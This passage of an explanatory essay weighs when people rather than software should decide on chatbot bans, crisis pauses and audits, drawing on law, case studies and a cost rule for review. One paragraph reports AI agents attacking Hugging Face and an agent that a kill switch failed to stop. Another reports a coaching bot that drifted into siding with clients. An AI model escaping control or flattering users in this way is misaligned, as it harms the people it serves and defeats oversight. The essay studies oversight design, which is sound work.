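If she lives in Lyon, Article 22 of the GDPR is her best argument. She uses the chatbot for paid work, so the ban probably affects her significantly, and the provider must show that an exception applies. If the provider relies on the contract exception, she can insist that a person with the power to reverse the ban consider her explanation. She can also ask how the software reached its decision. Article 20(6) of the DSA would give her a second argument if the service, or the part she used, counts as a platform, but neither law guarantees her an answer before Friday.

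If she lives in Sacramento, her options depend largely on the provider's terms of use. SB 53 and SB 243 don't give her a right to an explanation of the ban or an appeal to a person. If the provider publicly promised that people review bans or appeals but left hers to software, she or the state could argue that the promise was deceptive, under the same kind of law that the eight states are using against OpenAI. That legal risk gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, and OpenAI's wording, "may reassess," would give her very little to enforce.

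## Which decisions should stay with people?

The law lets developers automate most decisions about their users, so they have to choose which ones to automate. Hardly anyone wants a person to approve every answer a chatbot gives. People disagree mostly about whether a person should decide what happens to the user afterwards, and whether adding a person to the process helps.

### People write the rules and software applies them

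In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Dave Willner (2026) says that the hardest part of moderation has always been turning a person's sense of what crosses a line into something a machine can apply consistently, rather than handling the volume. Companies used to accept that their classifiers would only approximate the policy, and they paid reviewers to catch the mistakes. A model that reads the policy spares them months of relabelling when the rules change, so the people who write the policy control every later decision. Willner has worked in online safety for nearly two decades, and he has a commercial interest in the argument because he co-founded Zentropi, the company behind the policy-reading model CoPE.

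Willner's example comes from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which users had asked to undress real people in photographs. He described the requests he wanted to catch, supplied real examples from X, and had a working labeller in about an hour. It recognised euphemisms and requests in several languages. He had a software agent collect the examples because he didn't want to read them.

Willner had tested the labeller only on the examples from X and expected it to do somewhat worse elsewhere. He concedes that a machine may not be able to apply a standard like "this feels creepy", and recommends the method for categories where people can reasonably agree on what the policy means. That excludes some of the hardest cases. A request to remove someone's clothes is recognisable from its wording, but no edit to the policy can reveal whether the dismissed man means to hurt his manager.

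Editing the policy also affects only future decisions. If a badly written rule gets someone banned and the company later rewrites it, the ban stands until somebody reopens the case. Willner's argument is therefore most convincing for blocking requests, the only kind of decision his example covers.

### Software blocks answers and people punish users

In its April 2026 statement on violence, OpenAI treats decisions about accounts differently from decisions about answers. Trained staff assess a case before the company bans an account or refers the case to the police. The argument for this division is that a ban, unlike blocking an answer, can wait for someone to read the context. OpenAI may also notify a teenager's parents of possible acute distress when both its software and its reviewers have detected the signs.

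This limit has been hard to maintain. The account pauses that OpenAI announced six months later may take effect before anyone reads the conversation. The number of bans also makes human review difficult, since Anthropic bans about 63,000 accounts a day and spending five minutes on each would take more than 650 people working eight-hour days.

A defender of OpenAI's approach could reply that many of those bans need no review, because intent is not in question when an account is registered in an unsupported country or is one of a thousand identical spam accounts. This is sensible, but it replaces the simple distinction between decisions about answers and decisions about accounts with a judgment about which mistakes are likely and how much harm they would do.

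### People decide when rights or safety are at stake

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud without anyone checking the accusations. The system flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them rarely checked. If they didn't answer, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, reports that a later audit found 93% of these fully automated accusations to be wrong. After a class-action lawsuit, the state promised to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

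Frank Pasquale, a law professor whose work Crootof and colleagues discuss, wants AI to assist people rather than replace them, and argues that the two together serve the public better than either alone. One argument for this view is that general rules fit some individuals badly. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates the risk of a medical treatment by assuming that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one can correct the estimate.

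Pasquale's claim about better results is open to challenge, because human–AI pairs in the experiments did worse on average than the better partner alone. Requiring a person to decide can also endanger the user it is meant to protect. If software had to wait for a reviewer before interrupting a conversation about suicide, help might arrive too late. One answer is to let software take temporary steps immediately and have a person decide on any lasting ones.

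Requiring human review accomplishes little if the review can be superficial. Tech Policy Press points out that the European right to human intervention comes with no guidance on how to judge the quality of that intervention.

### A required reviewer can give false assurance

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, thinks such requirements can themselves do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The promise of a human check then makes a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. When the system makes a mistake, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

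Green has applied part of this argument to private companies. Commenting on Google's bans of Gmail accounts, he said that reviewers have many cases and tight schedules, and that people may not be good at judging such bans (summarised in Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025).

Crootof and colleagues describe a similar mistake by lawmakers, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice that people handle context better than software does, so they add a person to the automated system and expect the strengths of both. They may instead get a slow process in which the person defers to the software.

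A person overseeing an automated system may also take the blame for a design they did not choose. After two Boeing 737 Max crashes killed 346 people, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a flaw in the automated flight-control system, which the pilots' training materials had not adequately explained. In 2017 the USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors, after a confusing touchscreen system let the crew transfer steering control without realising it. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. A contractor who has ten seconds to approve banning a user from ChatGPT or Claude could be in a similar position.

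Michigan's figures are the best evidence for keeping human reviewers. When a person reviewed the MIDAS accusations, 44% were still wrong, a terrible result but less than half the error rate of the software alone. Green accepts that simply removing human oversight would be a mistake. He proposes that agencies first show that the software suits the decision and that the planned oversight works, then submit their case to public review. A chatbot developer could apply the same test by publishing its reviewers' error rates before presenting those reviewers as a safeguard.

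*Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, proposes moving legal liability from the people who supervise a system to those who design it. A company could then gain less by hiring reviewers to take the blame, and would have more reason to give them the time and authority they need.

### Robinson's case for redundancy

David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and criticised the company for having too few safeguards of any kind. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI and its competitors work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than nuclear power stations or airports. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's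 safety culture is broken* reports that he cited the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

Robinson was talking about agents that escape control, not the review of conversations, and he said OpenAI's habit of releasing models and learning from the results had worked well for chatbots. But his view of human error applies to reviewers too. In an interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he described an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. Aviation has fail-safes that keep that mistake from causing a crash. By this standard, leaving the final decision to a person is not enough, because nothing catches that person's mistake. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had no second check that would have reopened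 the decision not to call the police.

OpenAI has a serious argument for learning by release, because planning alone will miss some failures that appear only in use. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that AI will improve through a series of systems, and that experience with each one is how to make the next one safe. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the company was leaning towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. Robinson answers that a company can't learn from a loss of control it can't reverse. OpenAI responded to the growing criticism by saying that it keeps tightening its procedures and will pause training or delay a launch when necessary, according to ynet's *עוד בכיר נוטש את OpenAI ומזהיר*.

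Redundancy costs money, and reviewers have limited time, so a company still has to decide which cases deserve a second look.

### A rule for allocating review

A simple rule compares the harm that a review prevents with what the review costs. Let *m* be the software's error rate, *h* the error rate after a person has reviewed the case, *C* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of the review. A company should send the case to a person when:

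(*m* − *h*) × *C* > *R*

Suppose the software is wrong in 10% of cases, human review reduces this to 4%, and each review costs $3 (five minutes of work at $36 an hour). Review is then worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than $50. It prevents an average of $1.20 of harm per case when a mistake costs $20, and $300 when a mistake costs $5,000.

These averages can conceal where review is useful. Suppose a fifth of the cases are doubtful and the rest are clear:

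| Cases | Share of all cases | Error before review | Error after review | Review pays if a mistake costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubtful | 20% | 42% | 12% | $10 |
| Clear | 80% | 2% | 2% | Never pays |
| All | 100% | 10% | 4% | $50 |

Human review is justified for a $20 mistake in doubtful cases but not for a $5,000 mistake in clear ones, where the reviewer corrects nothing. A company therefore needs to measure how much its reviewers improve each type of decision. If they make the results worse, as people did when they overruled software on fake hotel reviews, human review isn't justified, however much an error costs.

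The rule can also mislead a company that counts all errors alike. Imagine that software bans 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly. Reviewers lift 80 of the wrongful bans but also reinstate 20 dangerous users. Mistakes fall from 100 to 40, or from 10% to 4% of the accounts. But if a wrongful ban does $500 of harm and a reinstated dangerous user does $5,000, the total harm rises from $50,000 to $110,000. The company has to estimate the two kinds of error separately and weight each by the harm it does.

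Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, or roughly $480 a case. If human review lowered the error rate from 93% to 44%, each review was worth about $230 in avoided refunds alone. The true benefit could have been smaller, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the others, but a $3 review would have been worthwhile unless the benefit was tiny.

### What the rule leaves out

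The answer depends on whose costs go into *C*. When software wrongly bans a freelance translator, the developer may lose a $20 subscription and the translator a $5,000 contract. A $3 review is worth doing if *C* includes her losses, but not if it counts only the developer's. A company that uses the rule to maximise its profit will review too few bans unless harming users also costs it money, through the law, its customers or bad publicity.

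Including users' losses raises a fairness problem, because the rule then favours people with more money at stake. A consultant's account would get a careful review but a student's would not, even if both were innocent. The rule is also based only on the total number of errors, so a system could pass even if its mistakes fell mainly on speakers of one dialect. A company could limit this by setting a maximum error rate for every group of users, even where the extra reviews cost more than they save.

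Some effects of human review can be included in *R*. Reading a private conversation intrudes on the user, which raises *R*. A reviewed case also supplies a new label for training and testing the software, which partly offsets the burden of the review.

Other reasons for involving people have little to do with the number of errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a person might play in an automated decision, and correcting mistakes is only one of them. A person can give reasons that the user can challenge, or take responsibility if the decision is wrong. Some people also consider it an affront to dignity for a machine alone to decide something important about them. Human review can also slow a system down, which can prevent it from banning thousands of users before anyone notices a fault.

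These roles call for different people. Someone who explains a ban needs to understand the software's decision, but someone accountable for the ban needs the authority to reverse it. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to specify what the person is there to do. They also include a "warm body" role, whose purpose is to preserve a human job.

### Checking what the software did not flag

The allocation rule works only for cases somebody knows about. An auditor can look for cases the software missed by checking a random sample of unflagged conversations.

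If an auditor reads 30,000 random conversations and finds nothing harmful, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful conversations is below about one in 10,000. This is because, if the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. But if there are 100 million conversations, up to about 10,000 harmful ones could remain undetected.

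That result would have taken 2,500 hours of reading at five minutes per conversation. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take 250,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful conversation, but people tend to miss rare targets. An auditor who missed 30% of the harmful conversations could rule out only rates above about one in 7,000, so more than 14,000 might remain.

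Targeted sampling finds more harmful conversations than random sampling for the same effort. The auditor could start with conversations that a differently designed classifier marks as suspicious, or with accounts that the software has flagged several times without acting. If 10,000 harmful conversations went unflagged and half of them are among 100,000 that the second classifier marks, then one in 20 of those is harmful, and the auditor would find about 100 by reading 2,000 of them. A random sample of 2,000 from all the traffic would probably contain none.

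From those 100 discoveries, the auditor could estimate that the suspicious group contains roughly 4,000 to 6,000 harmful conversations. The auditor would learn nothing about the other 5,000, which both classifiers missed. An auditor therefore needs a targeted sample to find failures to fix and a random sample to put an upper limit on how many more there could be. The auditor also has to keep the two results separate or weight them by the size of each group. Otherwise, the auditor would wrongly report that one in 20 of all conversations was harmful.

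If the chatbot needlessly interrupted one conversation in 200, a random sample of 30,000 conversations would also contain about 150 false alarms, enough to estimate the false alarm rate fairly precisely.

When auditors find a mistake, they want to know why the software made it. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety model that decides without writing out its reasoning. This takes about 57 milliseconds, versus 792 for a comparable reasoning model. If an auditor asks for an explanation, a second model writes one based on the first model's internal calculations. Another language model judged up to 88% of these explanations acceptable. An acceptable explanation can still be wrong about what caused the decision, so auditors could use it as a lead but not as proof.

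### Human review of AI coaching

Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, combines most of these ideas in an AI coach that clients can use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes 352,649 conversations over ten months. It argues against having a clinician review every output, because people who watch for rare failures soon lose concentration. The company's clinicians instead design the system, review selected conversations and correct the software when they find a pattern of mistakes.

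Before launch, psychologists wrote the coach's instructions and the test cases. In one test, a simulated client asks for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that they are taking more than the prescribed dose of a medicine. The coach may help people practise skills from therapy, but it must not diagnose, recommend medicines or handle a crisis.

One language model writes the coach's replies while another checks the client's messages for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis or violence from a partner. If the concern is mild, the system asks about the client's safety and offers resources. If it is serious, the system pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist. The software makes the urgent decision to pause access temporarily, but the therapist, who knows the client, decides whether to restore it.

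Afterwards, another automated check scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy and safety. Clinicians prioritize conversations in which the safety system intervened, and read a larger share of the long and low-scoring ones. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

This reading exposed two faults that the software had not corrected. The safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. The coach was also siding with clients in their quarrels with other people, because it carried so much of the earlier conversation forward that it gradually adopted the client's view. The company reduced how much history it could use. Scult and colleagues say that follow-up checks confirmed both improvements and that the new thresholds did not weaken the detection of real danger, but they give no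 figures.

Clinicians found low quality about four times as often in flagged conversations as in unflagged ones. The flags were useful, but the software could still have missed many poor conversations. If it flagged 10% of conversations, it would catch only about 31% of the poor ones, because the unflagged group is nine times as large. At the same ratio, it would have to flag 20% to catch half. Scult and colleagues don't report what share of conversations the software flagged or how many the clinicians read.

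The study is better evidence that such a design can operate at this scale than that it keeps people safer, because it had no comparison group and doesn't report how many dangerous messages the safety model missed. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, and the other two advise the company or collaborate with it on research.

The coach also has an advantage over ChatGPT because every client already has a therapist who can receive an alert. OpenAI's nearest equivalents are its notifications to parents and a feature it announced in April 2026 that would let adults name a trusted contact. A parent or friend may know the user better than any reviewer, but usually isn't trained in what to do next.
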